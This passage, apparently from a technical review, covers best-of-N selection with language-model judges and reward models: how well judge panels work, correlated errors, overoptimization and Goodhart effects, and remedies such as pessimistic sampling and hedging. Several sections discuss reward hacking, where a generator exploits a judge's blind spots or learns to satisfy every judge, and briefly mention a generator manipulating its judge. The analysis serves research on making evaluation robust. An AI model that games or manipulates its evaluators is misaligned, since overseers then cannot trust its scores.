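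Specific criteria can replace a reference on such tasks. Zhang and colleagues used medical and scientific questions, each with its own list of points a good answer should cover. Two mid-sized judges picked answers that beat a single answer in all 32 settings, by an average of 7.8 points with 4 candidates and 17.2 points with 40. A larger model graded the picked answers against the same lists, so the gains show that the judges could find the answers that best met the criteria. How much patients or scientists would benefit depends on whether the lists cover what matters to them.

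## Whether a panel corrects the errors of a single judge

A developer who has no better judge can use several judges and combine their scores. If the judges make different mistakes, an answer that misleads one probably won't mislead the others, so combining the scores cancels many of the errors. Panels help, but usually much less than one would expect from the number of judges, because language models often make the same mistakes.

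### The case for panels

The classic argument for voting is the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It assumes that each voter chooses between two options, is right with probability p, and errs independently of the others. If p is above one half, a majority vote is right more often than a single voter, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the panel grows. With p = 70%, a panel of three is right 78% of the time and a panel of nine 90%. Voting lowers accuracy when p is below one half, as it is on questions that mislead most of the judges. With p = 40%, a panel of nine is right only 27% of the time.

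Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024), in *Replacing Judges with Juries*, applied this idea to language models. They compared a panel of three fairly small models from different companies (Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5) with GPT-4, the usual single judge at the time. In three question-answering tests, each judge decided whether an answer matched a reference, and the panel's verdict was the majority vote. On difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena, the judges compared each tested model's answer with a baseline answer, and the panel averaged their scores.

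| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 | 0.817 |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 | 0.817 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 | 0.883 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 | 0.883 |
| Panel of three | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 | 0.917 |

The first three columns show agreement with human annotators as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The last column shows the correlation with a ranking of models based on human votes. The panel scored higher than GPT-4 on every test and cost seven to eight times less.

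GPT-4 scored lower partly because of its prompt. Telling it not to overthink raised its kappa on Natural Questions from 0.627 to 0.725. The tests were also easier than best-of-N selection because the judges either had a reference answer or ranked whole models, and ranking whole models averages out many errors on individual prompts.

### Ensembles of reward models

In 2023, *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* tested groups of five small reward models, trained on the same data with different random seeds, that chose from as many as 12,500 answers. A larger reward model measured true quality. The groups outperformed a single member by up to about 30%, or about 75% when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. With the wrong labels, choosing by the mean score eventually lowered quality, but choosing by the minimum score, or by the mean with a penalty for disagreement,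 did not.

Panel members that differ only in their final training may be too similar to correct each other's errors. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five versions of the T5 language model from scratch with different random seeds, then trained five reward models from each. The 25 reward models were about equally accurate on held-out data, yet two with different pretraining picked different winners from the same 16 answers more than half the time. When the largest versions selected summaries, the winners beat ordinary summaries 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with five that shared their pretraining, and 90.0% with five that were pretrained separately.

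Judges that were pretrained separately still shared some errors. When Eisenstein and colleagues used groups of these judges for reinforcement learning, about half of an assistant's answers became lists, compared with roughly 8% in the human preference data, and summaries doubled in length. Averaging could not prevent these changes because every judge in the group rewarded them. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves more generally that if the judges share a bias, training converges on whatever their biased average score favors.

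### How shared errors limit a panel

The benefit of averaging depends on how strongly the judges' errors correlate. Let a judge's score be true quality plus an error, leaving out any constant that the judge adds to every answer in the pool. If J judges have errors with variance σ² and average correlation ρ, the error of their mean score has variance

σ² · (1/J + (J − 1)ρ/J)

This follows from adding up J variances of σ² and J(J − 1) covariances of ρσ², then dividing by J². As J grows, the first term disappears and the variance approaches ρσ², the shared error that averaging cannot remove. The number of effective votes is

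J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

which is the number of independent judges whose mean would be equally accurate. It can never exceed 1/ρ.

Suppose quality and each judge's error both have a variance of 1, so that a single judge has a within-prompt correlation of 0.71. With ρ = 0.39, a value measured on real judges, nine judges raise the correlation to 0.83. Nine independent judges would raise it to 0.95. The normal model turns these correlations into expected results for a pool of 16, in standard deviations of true quality:

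| Judges | Effective votes | Within-prompt correlation | True gain | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 1.69 | 0.79 | 1.40 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 1.95 | 0.81 | 1.44 | 0.74 |
| 9 | 2.18 | 0.83 | 1.46 | 0.67 |
| Unlimited | 2.56 | 0.85 | 1.50 | 0.58 |
| 9, independent | 9.00 | 0.95 | 1.68 | 0.19 |

Nine judges increase the true gain by 17% and cut the overstatement by 46%, so a panel improves the accuracy of the winner's score more than it improves the winner. Three judges provide 60% of the extra gain that an unlimited panel would. A single judge could match the nine-judge gain by choosing from 32 candidates instead of 16, which takes 32 judge calls instead of 144, but larger pools bring their own risks.

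### Measurements of effective votes

The correlation of 0.39 comes from Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, decided whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. Each of the 1,000 sentence pairs from a dataset called MNLI had labels from 100 people, and Kohli counted a judge as wrong if it disagreed with the most common human label. The nine judges were worth 2.18 effective votes. Their majority vote was right on 72.0% of the pairs, compared with 71.8% for the best member, Qwen3-32B. Kohli repeated the test on two similar datasets and on the answer pairs of RewardBench:

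| Dataset | Effective votes | Panel | Best member | Prediction for independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

All nine judges agreed on 319 of the MNLI pairs, and 9.1% of these unanimous verdicts were wrong. If the judges' errors had been independent, about 0.02% would have been wrong. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike, which lowered the effective number of votes to 1.94.

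However, nine effective votes is too high a standard for such ambiguous material. Kohli also drew ten human labels at random for each pair. These labels were independent by construction, but they were worth only 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes because people's errors cluster on the ambiguous pairs. The nine model judges still fell well short of that, and were worth 2.67 effective votes on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed.

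*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) reports a similar test with newer models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. On samples from the same three sentence datasets, 32 judges provided between 1.97 and 2.23 effective votes. At reproducing the full spread of human opinion, rather than only the most common label, the 32 judges did as well as 2.3 to 3.75 randomly chosen people. They reached at least 94% of the estimated limit for an endlessly growing panel of such models.

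### Why these results fit together

Kohli's findings and those of Verga and colleagues may seem contradictory because the two papers use different baselines. Kohli compares the panel with its best member, while the headline comparison by Verga and colleagues in *Replacing Judges with Juries* is with GPT-4, which was not on the panel. Kohli describes the latter as a comparison with the average judge, which is not quite right. The panel in *Replacing Judges with Juries* had a kappa 0.014 higher than its best member's on Natural Questions and 0.004 higher on TriviaQA, but 0.006 lower on HotpotQA. It had a clearer lead only on Chatbot Arena.

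The majority vote of Kohli's nine-judge panel was 4.5 percentage points more accurate on MNLI than the panel's average judge, who was right 67.5% of the time.

A developer usually doesn't know which judge is best for a new task. Kohli identified the best panel members using the correct labels, and in the tests by Verga and colleagues the best member changed from one dataset to another. A panel therefore reduces the risk of relying on a poor judge. A developer with enough labelled examples to identify the best judge may not need a panel.

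### What agreement cannot reveal

Judges can agree because they share a bias, so agreement alone doesn't show that a verdict is right, though developers often treat it as evidence. If three judges all give a long answer one point more than a short one, the long answer may really be better by a point, or the two may be equally good and all three judges may overrate length.

Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that no calculation on the judges' scores alone can measure the error they share. Each score is the answer's true quality plus the judge's error, so adding any property of the answer to true quality and subtracting it from every judge's error leaves all the scores unchanged. Measuring shared error therefore requires an outside check or additional assumptions about how the judges make mistakes.

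Disagreement measures the other part of the error. If it is the average squared distance between the judges' scores and their mean, its expected value is

σ² · (J − 1)(1 − ρ)/J

provided that no judge is consistently harsher than the others on that prompt. Adding this to the error variance of the panel's mean gives exactly σ², so for judges of a given quality, less disagreement means more shared error. With nine judges and σ² = 1, raising ρ from 0.39 to 0.9 lowers expected disagreement from 0.54 to 0.09, but doubles the panel's error variance from 0.46 to 0.91.

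Errors in the reference labels used to check judges can also make the judges seem more alike than they are. If the label for an answer is wrong, every accurate judge appears to make the same mistake. Afrin and Shihab show that random noise in the reference is indistinguishable from shared error, and that a second reference with independent errors would remove the distortion. Two such references are hard to find. When Afrin and Shihab tried two separate models as references, the models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

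They also derive a limit on how much selection can exploit a panel's errors. If the error of the mean score has tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance v, the winner's expected overstatement is at most

√(2v · log N)

plus any constant that the panel adds to all answers. The winner's expected quality falls short of the best candidate's by at most twice this amount. For the nine judges in the example, the limit on overstatement at N = 16 is 1.59, well above the 0.67 that the normal model predicts. The limit grows slowly, rising by only 41% from N = 16 to N = 256. However, it assumes that the error distribution stays fixed, and training on the winners can change that distribution.

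### Panels in selection tests

Kohli's results come from classification tasks, so they may not predict how panels behave in best-of-N, where errors matter only if they differ between answers to the same prompt. The correlation of those errors could be higher or lower than 0.39.

Afrin and Shihab tested selection directly, with five judges and 32 candidate answers to each GSM8K problem. The generator was SmolLM2-360M, a very small model that solved 3% of the problems. On 120 test problems, selecting by the five judges' mean score gave a correct answer 10.0% of the time, while perfect selection would have reached 36.7%. The panel beat single judges by 2.8 percentage points in average quality (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). It also cut overstatement by 0.107 on the judges' calibrated scale (interval 0.080 to 0.139). As the normal model predicts, the effect on overstatement was much clearer than the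 effect on quality.

No other way of combining the scores clearly beat the plain mean. Choosing by the minimum, penalising disagreement, and weighting judges by their error correlations each reached 10.8%, one more correct answer out of 120 than the mean. The single judge that had done best on separate problems reached only 7.5%. With so few correct answers, the test could not have detected moderate differences between the methods.

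Larger experiments show that how the judges are weighted can matter a great deal when they differ in quality. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025) used 33 judges, a mix of reward models and prompted language models, to choose among 100 answers per question. The judges' success rates differed by up to 37.5 percentage points. Weights learned from the correct answers beat the plain mean by up to 11.2 points, but when only 1% of the answers had labels, accuracy fell by 20.1% on average.

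In *FUSE*, Lee, Ma and colleagues (2026) estimate weights without labels. Their method turns each judge's scores into yes-or-no verdicts and infers from the patterns of agreement which judges are probably reliable. It assumes that most judges are better than chance and that their errors are roughly independent within any group of three. It chooses the cut-off scores to make the independence assumption fit as well as possible. If most judges shared a strong bias, the method could rate the biased judges as accurate.

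Lee and colleagues tested it on the same pools of 100 answers and on two sets of difficult questions with 50 answers each. The table shows the share of questions for which each method selected a correct answer:

| Generator and questions | Random choice | Best single judge | Plain mean | FUSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, GPQA Diamond | 42.3% | 50.8% | 57.6% | 64.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, MMLU Pro | 69.9% | 85.6% | 87.0% | 91.4% |
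| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH-500 | 49.9% | 82.8% | 75.2% | 83.9% |
| Qwen3-30B, IMO Shortlist | 53.3% | 59.7% | 63.8% | 63.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, Humanity's Last Exam | 52.1% | 53.5% | 51.4% | 54.3% |

These results favour panels more than Kohli's do. The plain mean beat the best single judge on all five benchmarks with the 70-billion-parameter generator, even though Lee and colleagues used the correct answers to identify that judge, but the mean did worse than the best judge on four of the five with the 8-billion-parameter generator.

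Differences in the judges' quality help explain the mixed results. If two judges have independent errors with variances of 1 and 4, their plain mean has an error variance of 1.25, which is worse than the better judge alone. Giving the better judge 80% of the weight lowers the variance to 0.8. On the problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad shortlist, the nine judges were about equally good and their errors were nearly independent, so the plain mean worked as well as FUSE. Its lead over the best judge was about five problems out of 123.

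On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions, choosing answers by the plain mean of seven judges' scores did slightly worse than picking at random. Averaging cannot make up for most of the judges being unable to tell right answers from wrong ones. FUSE gained only 2.2 percentage points over random choice.

Panels have also had little success at grading answers against written criteria. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that taking the median of several judges did not reliably beat the best single judge on any dataset. On 83 questions that an inexpensive decision model had answered confidently but wrongly, the median of three large language models gave the same wrong answer 82 times. This suggests that different kinds of judges share errors, but some of the reference labels may also be wrong.

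### Choosing a panel

A less accurate judge can improve a panel more than a more accurate one if its errors are less correlated with those of the other judges. Suppose two strong judges each have an error variance of 1 and their errors have a correlation of 0.8. The mean of their scores has an error variance of 0.90. Replacing one of them with a weaker judge, whose error variance is 1.5 but whose errors have a correlation of only 0.2 with the remaining judge's, lowers this to 0.75.

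Li and colleagues found the same effect in their pool of 32 models. They evaluated every panel of five and of seven on four datasets, and compared them with the panels of the most accurate individual judges. In all eight cases, replacing at most two members improved both accuracy and the diversity of the judges' errors. The replacements ranked 15th to 32nd in individual accuracy, and the models they replaced ranked 1st to 6th. When Li and colleagues chose the swaps that increased diversity most without lowering accuracy, diversity rose by 25% to 56%, but accuracy rose by only 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. They tested the panels on the same 1,000 items they had used to choose them, so some of the improvement in accuracy could be due to chance.

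Choosing judges from different companies is a poor substitute for measuring how their errors correlate. In Kohli's data, the average error correlation was about 0.44 within a family and 0.39 between families. The three most correlated pairs each combined judges from two families, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping only the best judge from each family reduced the effective votes from 2.18 to 1.93. Dropping Gemini from the full panel raised the panel's accuracy by 1.3 points.

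A judge's model family matters more when the candidates come from different generators. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reports that judges from all four families tested favoured answers from their own family, so a panel's make-up can change which answer wins.

For best-of-N, developers should measure how correlated the judges' errors are among answers to the same prompt, using tasks where they can check quality. A panel of three to five judges is a sensible starting point, since Kohli's first five judges provided 90% of the effective votes of all nine. The plain mean is a good default if the judges are about equally accurate. If their accuracy is very unequal, developers should weight the judges or drop the weakest ones.

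*CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) assigns judges to benchmark questions in turn, so that each judge's harshness or leniency averages out with no more judge calls than a single judge would need. With five judge calls per question, a single randomly chosen judge disagreed with the full panel about the best model 51% of the time, and rotation reduced this to 20%. In best-of-N, the same judge must score all the answers in a pool, because otherwise an answer could win by drawing a lenient judge. Rotating judges between prompts would avoid this problem and could keep one judge's preferences from dominating the training data, but it would not make the selection on any single prompt more accurate.

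An outside check can help a panel more than another model can. Shu (2026), in *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, replaced one judge's vote on programming tasks with the result of running a test suite. The number of effective votes barely changed, but accuracy rose by 10.4 to 23.3 percentage points on decisions where a single vote could change the outcome. Accuracy on the other decisions did not change, since one vote cannot overturn a larger majority. When tests are available, letting them reject an answer outright therefore makes more sense than counting them as one vote among many. This matters most in training, where a generator can learn to satisfy every judge at once, as happened with Zhou's panel of three model families.

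## How large the pool can get before quality falls

A larger pool is more likely to contain an excellent answer, but also more likely to contain one that the judge badly overrates. As the pool size N grows, the true quality of the selected answer can therefore keep rising, level off or fall, depending mainly on the judge's largest errors.

### Ordinary noise and rare large errors

Suppose a judge's score is true quality plus independent normal noise, both with a variance of 1. Half of the winner's apparent advantage is then real, whatever the pool size. Now suppose a second judge has the same noise and also a blind spot: one answer in 1,000 contains something that always earns it the top score, and these answers are only average in quality. A pool of N contains no such answer with probability 0.999^N, so the second judge's true gain is the first judge's gain multiplied by that probability.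 In standard deviations of true quality, the results are:

| N | Apparent gain, normal noise | True gain, normal noise | True gain, with blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.23 |
| 64 | 3.31 | 1.66 | 1.55 |
| 256 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.55 |
| 1,024 | 4.59 | 2.30 | 0.82 |
| 4,096 | 5.13 | 2.56 | 0.04 |

If the judge's errors are only normally distributed noise, quality keeps rising with N, although selecting from 4,096 candidates gains only about twice as much as selecting from 16. With the blind spot, quality peaks at around N = 130, and by N = 4,096 selection is almost worthless. If the overrated answers were worse than average, selecting from that many would be worse than picking at random. Up to N = 16 the two judges give nearly the same results, and a test on a few hundred answers would probably not reveal the difference.

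Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove general versions of both outcomes in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They treat the score as quality plus an independent error and study the expected quality of answers that score above a threshold as the threshold rises. If the error has light tails, meaning that large errors become rare faster than exponentially, expected quality grows without limit, provided that quality has no maximum. If the error has much heavier tails than quality, expected quality falls back to the generator's average, because an extreme score almost always comes from an extreme error in scoring an ordinary answer.

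To test whether the tails are light or heavy in practice, Kwa and colleagues used the reward model Starling 7B-alpha to score 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model. The scores were roughly normal, which suggests light tails. A direct search for text that Starling scores too highly raised the score only from an average of 0.33 to 2.24, and the Llama model would write that text with a probability of about e^(−1340), so no real pool would contain it. However, the theorem that quality won't fall when tails are light also requires errors to be independent of quality, which Kwa and colleagues say "seems to be violated in practice". Even with light tails, quality can fall if the judge's errors are concentrated in bad answers.

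Best-of-N can multiply the probability of any answer by at most N, which gives some protection against extreme scores. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that, for a broad class of heavy-tailed scores, the winner's expected score grows no faster than a power of log N. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty has no such limit in theory, because it can give a tiny probability to answers with enormous scores. But true quality can still fall back when the score is limited, as it does in the last column of the table.

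### The first systematic measurements

Gao and colleagues measured the decline in quality in 2022. They used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters, because human ratings would have been too expensive. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs. They then used the smaller models as judges to choose among up to 60,000 answers from a 1.2-billion-parameter generator, and scored the chosen answers with the gold model.

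Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between selected and ordinary answers. The gold score, measured from the generator's average, followed

R = d(a − b·d)

where a and b are positive constants that depend on the judge. Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing results up to N = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

The slope of R is a − 2b·d, which is zero at d = a/(2b). Quality peaks there, with a gain of a²/(4b). (A caption in the paper gives a/(2b) as the maximum score, but it is the position of the maximum.) For an invented judge with a = 1 and b = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, or 4 nats. By the KL formula for best-of-N, this corresponds to N ≈ 150:

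| N | 4 | 16 | 64 | 150 | 1,000 | 60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True gain | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.66 |

The gain curve is very flat near its peak. If the peak is at d*, the gain at d as a share of the maximum is 1 − (1 − d/d*)², so missing d* by 30% loses only 9% of the gain. A pool of 16 achieves 90% of the maximum with about a tenth of the candidates used at the peak, which is a good reason to choose an N below the estimated peak.

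Quality fell more slowly with larger judges. Judges trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A generator with 6 billion parameters gained less from selection than a smaller one, but its quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-N to improve or damage quality, so a safe KL limit for one method does not carry over to the other.

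One prompt in the experiment was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With N = 10, a 12-million-parameter judge picked "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. With N = 100, it picked a sentence about tornadoes, which raised the judge's score from 0.23 to 0.90 but lowered the gold score to −0.34. With N = 30,000, it picked an answer about potholes, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than the sponge. The gold model therefore also makes mistakes. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup does not measure the gap between the gold labels and what people want.

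"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" (Gao et al., 2022) models the gain in true quality from best-of-N selection as d(a − bd), where d measures how far selection shifts the answers from the model's usual output and grows with N. Using Manheim and Garrabrant's classification of Goodhart effects, the paper links a to regressional Goodhart, the effect of random noise in the scores, and b mostly to extremal Goodhart, which occurs when selection reaches answers unlike those in the judge's training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in that data, the judge may keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

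Causal Goodhart arises when a judge relies on a feature that correlates with quality but does not cause it. For example, a judge may favor long answers because informative answers tend to be long, even though length does not make an answer informative. In adversarial Goodhart, the generator manipulates the judge. Gao and colleagues considered their models too weak to do this and warned that their scaling laws might break down for more capable ones.

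### Coverage and pessimistic sampling

A judge can be accurate on average and still fail with a large pool. Let ε² be the judge's mean squared error on the generator's ordinary answers. Because best-of-N can make any answer up to N times as likely, the mean squared error on the selected answers can be as high as N·ε², and the average error as high as ε√N. If quality runs from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.05, the limit on the average error is 0.2 at N = 16 and reaches 1, the full range, at N = 400.

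In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang and colleagues weigh this danger against the benefit of a larger pool. They compare the winner with an answer from an ideal distribution π*, and define the generator's coverage of that distribution as

C = average of π*(y)/π(y) over answers y drawn from π*

where π is the generator. If π* contains only the correct answers, in the same proportions as the generator produces them, C is 1 divided by the generator's accuracy on the prompt. An accuracy of 5% gives C = 20. Leaving out constants and a logarithmic factor, they prove that once N is large enough relative to C, best-of-N falls short of π* by at most

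C/N + ε√N

As the pool size N grows, one source of error shrinks because the pool is more likely to contain a good answer, while another grows because the judge's mistakes have more influence. The best N is on the order of (C/ε)^(2/3), so it is larger for harder prompts (higher C) and smaller for less accurate judges (higher ε).

Huang and colleagues also construct cases in which the loss grows in proportion to ε√N, so a better proof could not remove the second term. In the worst case, no method that uses the same generator and judge can guarantee a loss below ¼·ε√C. Best-of-N can exceed this limit even with the best choice of N, because its worst-case loss shrinks only as ε^(2/3). These results assume the least favourable judge with a given average error, and many real judges will do better.

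Their alternative, pessimistic sampling, gives each candidate a weight of (score − λ)/β, or zero if the score is below λ. The constant β sets the degree of caution, and the algorithm chooses λ so that the weights average 1. It then goes through the candidates, accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first one it accepts.

For example, if four answers score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 and β = 0.2, then λ is one third and the weights are 0, 0.33, 1.33 and 2.33. The top answer gets 58% of the total weight, whereas best-of-4 would always return it. When scores lie between 0 and 1, no answer can become more than about 1/β times as likely as it was before selection, however large the pool is. Increasing N therefore cannot magnify the judge's errors indefinitely, and with the right β the method matches the theoretical limit up to a constant factor.

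Huang and colleagues tested both methods with N = 8,192 and the small generator Phi-3-Mini. The figures show the percentage change in GSM8K accuracy compared with a single ordinary answer:

| Reward model | Parameters | Best-of-N | Pessimistic sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Gemma-RM | 2 billion | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| Llama-RM | 3 billion | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| Armo-RM | 7 billion | +13.1% | +12.4% |

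Pessimism prevented the damage from the weakest judge but made little difference with the two strongest. This fits the theory, which predicts that a well-tuned best-of-N is close to optimal when answers are either right or wrong. The comparison is slightly biased towards pessimism because the researchers picked the best β for each case but did not tune N.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026) argue in *From Curiosity to Caution* that this method is too conservative because it restrains every unusual answer, including good ones. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on the generator's ordinary answers. The network predicts poorly on unfamiliar answers, so they subtract its prediction error from the judge score. With Llama-3.2-3B as the generator and the OASST reward model as the judge, ordinary best-of-N peaked at 79.3% accuracy on GSM8K and fell to 71.5% at N = 512.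 With the penalty, accuracy at N = 512 was 81.1%.

Much of that improvement came from ignoring a poor reward model. Selecting the most typical answer, without using the reward model's score, gave 80.3% at N = 512. On BigBench-Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks, the same method gave 22.1%, compared with 11.0% for the combined method and 1.7% for the reward model alone.

### Why quality usually rises before it falls

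Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, examine the shape of the curve. With Q(u) again standing for average true quality at position u in the judge's ordering, the winner's expected quality changes with N at the rate

∫ Q(u)·(1 + N·log u)·u^(N−1) du, from 0 to 1

The factor 1 + N·log u is negative below u = e^(−1/N) and positive above it, so adding candidates moves probability from answers below that position to answers above it. At N = 16 the dividing point is 0.94, so a slightly larger pool helps if the top 6% of the ordering is better, on a weighted average, than the rest. At N = 64 the comparison is between the top 1.6% and the rest. If the judge ranks most answers well but goes wrong near the very top, enlarging the pool will raise quality at first and then lower it.

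Khalaf and colleagues conclude that, for any bounded measure of quality, the winner's expected quality changes direction at most once as N grows. The theorem is too general as stated. Suppose Q is 1 between positions 0.5 and 0.9 and again above 0.999, and 0 everywhere else. The winner's expected quality is then 0.9^N − 0.5^N + 1 − 0.999^N, which is 0.40 at N = 1, 0.61 at N = 3, 0.06 at N = 64 and 0.63 at N = 1,000, so it changes direction twice. The proof wrongly applies a theorem about a fixed function to one that changes with N. The conclusion does hold if Q changes direction at most once, which is plausible for a judge whose scores track quality everywhere except near the top. Even then, expected quality may rise throughout, fall throughout, or fall and then rise, instead of rising and then falling.

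Their remedy, hedging, requires a set of answers whose judge scores and true quality are both known. An algorithm called HedgeTune converts the scores to positions, estimates the rate of change described above and finds the N at which it is zero. Alternatively, the developer can keep N fixed and pick a candidate at random, with probabilities proportional to e^(λ·score). When λ is 0, every candidate is equally likely, and a very large λ reproduces best-of-N. HedgeTune looks for the λ at which a slightly stronger preference for high scores would no longer raise true quality. A third option is to draw the pool size at random from a Poisson distribution and add 1. When scores are uniformly distributed, this comes within 0.007 nats of the smallest KL divergence possible for a given average score.

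To test hedging, Khalaf and colleagues used judges with 44 million parameters, a larger reward model as the gold standard, and 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. Softened selection reached peak quality without the later decline in cases where quality had risen and then fallen. The best λ was 0, equivalent to not selecting at all, when the judge's scores conflicted with the gold model's from the start. In an artificial test where the judge was wrong only about the 5% of answers it scored highest, hedging raised quality by 10% compared with best-of-N from N ≈ 50 onwards.

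### How much data the judge has learned from

The safe pool size also depends on the judge's training data. Aouad and colleagues show that if M comparisons lie behind the judge and selection may shift the generator by at most K nats, the achievable gain scales as

√(min(log M, K))

when quality is normally distributed. The limit from K is the one that applies to any selection method. The limit from M comes from counting. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which only a fraction p are relevant to a given prompt. The data contain no information about any other answer, so the judge can do no better than find the best of roughly 2pM normal draws. This caps the gain at σ√(2·log(1 + 2pM)), where σ is the standard deviation of quality.

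Aouad and colleagues recommend setting K close to log(pM). A smaller K wastes information in the data, while a larger one adds risk without adding potential gain. For best-of-N, K is about log N − 1, so the rule implies an N of roughly 2.7·pM. Developers cannot use this to calculate N because nobody knows p for a real judge, but the rule does imply that a judge trained on more comparisons can support a larger pool. The supportable pool may grow more slowly with M than the rule suggests, since the gain that Aouad and colleagues prove achievable depends on the square root of M.

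Returns from more data also diminish quickly. With p = 1, increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises the upper limit on the gain by only 37%. Aouad and colleagues tested this pattern by training judges with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on that range of data, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. They recorded each judge's highest gain at any N up to 8,192. For the smallest judge, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks and log M explained 99.0%, compared with 57.1% for M itself. The results show that the peak gain grows very slowly with M, but they barely distinguish between the two logarithmic forms. They also don't test the recommended K, because the fits are only to the size of the peak gain.

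### Prompted judges and panels

These experiments all used trained reward models, and the clearest declines came from small ones. Prompted judges usually give only a few distinct scores, so answers in a large pool often tie for the top score. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the exact result for scores with ties. As N grows, accuracy converges to the share of correct answers among those given the judge's highest score. Once the pool contains several answers with that score, enlarging it only adds more ties.

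Suppose a judge gives 10 points to 10% of answers, of which 60% are correct, 9 points to 30%, of which 70% are correct, and lower scores to the rest, of which 30% are correct. A single answer is right 45% of the time. Choosing the highest-scoring of N answers raises accuracy to 64% at N = 7, but accuracy then falls toward 60% as N grows, because answers with 10 points are correct slightly less often than those with 9. Coarse scores thus limit both the gain and the damage, though the damage would be greater if most of the top-scoring answers were wrong.

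The plateau can be low even when a judge's errors are random. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) took a perfect checker for GSM8K answers and reversed some of its verdicts. The generator was right 20.9% of the time, and best-of-32 selection with the perfect checker was right 77.2% of the time. Reversing 10% of verdicts lowered this to 53.1%, and reversing 30% lowered it to 28.7%. Taking the most common answer, which needs no judge, was right 45.5% of the time.

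Experiments with prompted judges have mostly used pools too small to rule out a later decline. Zhang and colleagues measured gains that were still growing at N = 40, their largest pool, and Zhou's programming test stopped at N = 16.

Showing the judge all the candidates in one prompt creates a separate limit on pool size. Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Overwhelmed by Choice*, found that accuracy fell substantially as the number of options grew. Early favourites became harder to displace, and later options had less influence. Splitting the options into smaller groups and varying their order improved accuracy by about 20 percentage points at N = 160. This kind of failure is not evidence about the pool's quality, and a knockout with small matches would largely avoid it.

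A panel can delay the turning point if its judges overrate different answers. Suppose each of three judges independently overrates one answer in 1,000. If the panel selects by the median score, at least two judges must overrate an answer to inflate its score, which happens about three times in a million. The pool could then be hundreds of times larger before it contained as many overrated answers as it would with a single judge. If all three judges overrate the same answers, the panel has the same turning point as a single judge.

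Real panels lie between these extremes. Iyengar found that a third of wrong answers to MATH-500 problems were accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges. Taking the majority of more verdicts can even lower the plateau if it increases the acceptance of wrong answers by a larger factor than the acceptance of correct ones, as happened on MATH-500 but not on GPQA. Different judges are more useful than repeated calls to the same one. When Saad-Falcon and colleagues used language models to select answers to GPQA questions, the best single judge reached 61.1%, five differently worded calls to the same judge reached 57.2%, and five different judges reached 65.2%.

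### Finding the turning point with an outside check

The judge's score keeps rising with pool size even after true quality starts to fall, so it cannot be used to find the turning point. A developer needs a measure of quality that is independent of the judge, taken on prompts like those the system will face. The most efficient method is to sample one large pool per prompt, then collect both the judge's score and an independent quality measurement for every answer. The same data show how the quality of the selected answer changes at every pool size up to the one sampled.

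To do this, sort the m answers to a prompt from the lowest judge score to the highest. If we draw n of them at random, the answer at rank i is the winner with probability

C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(m, n)

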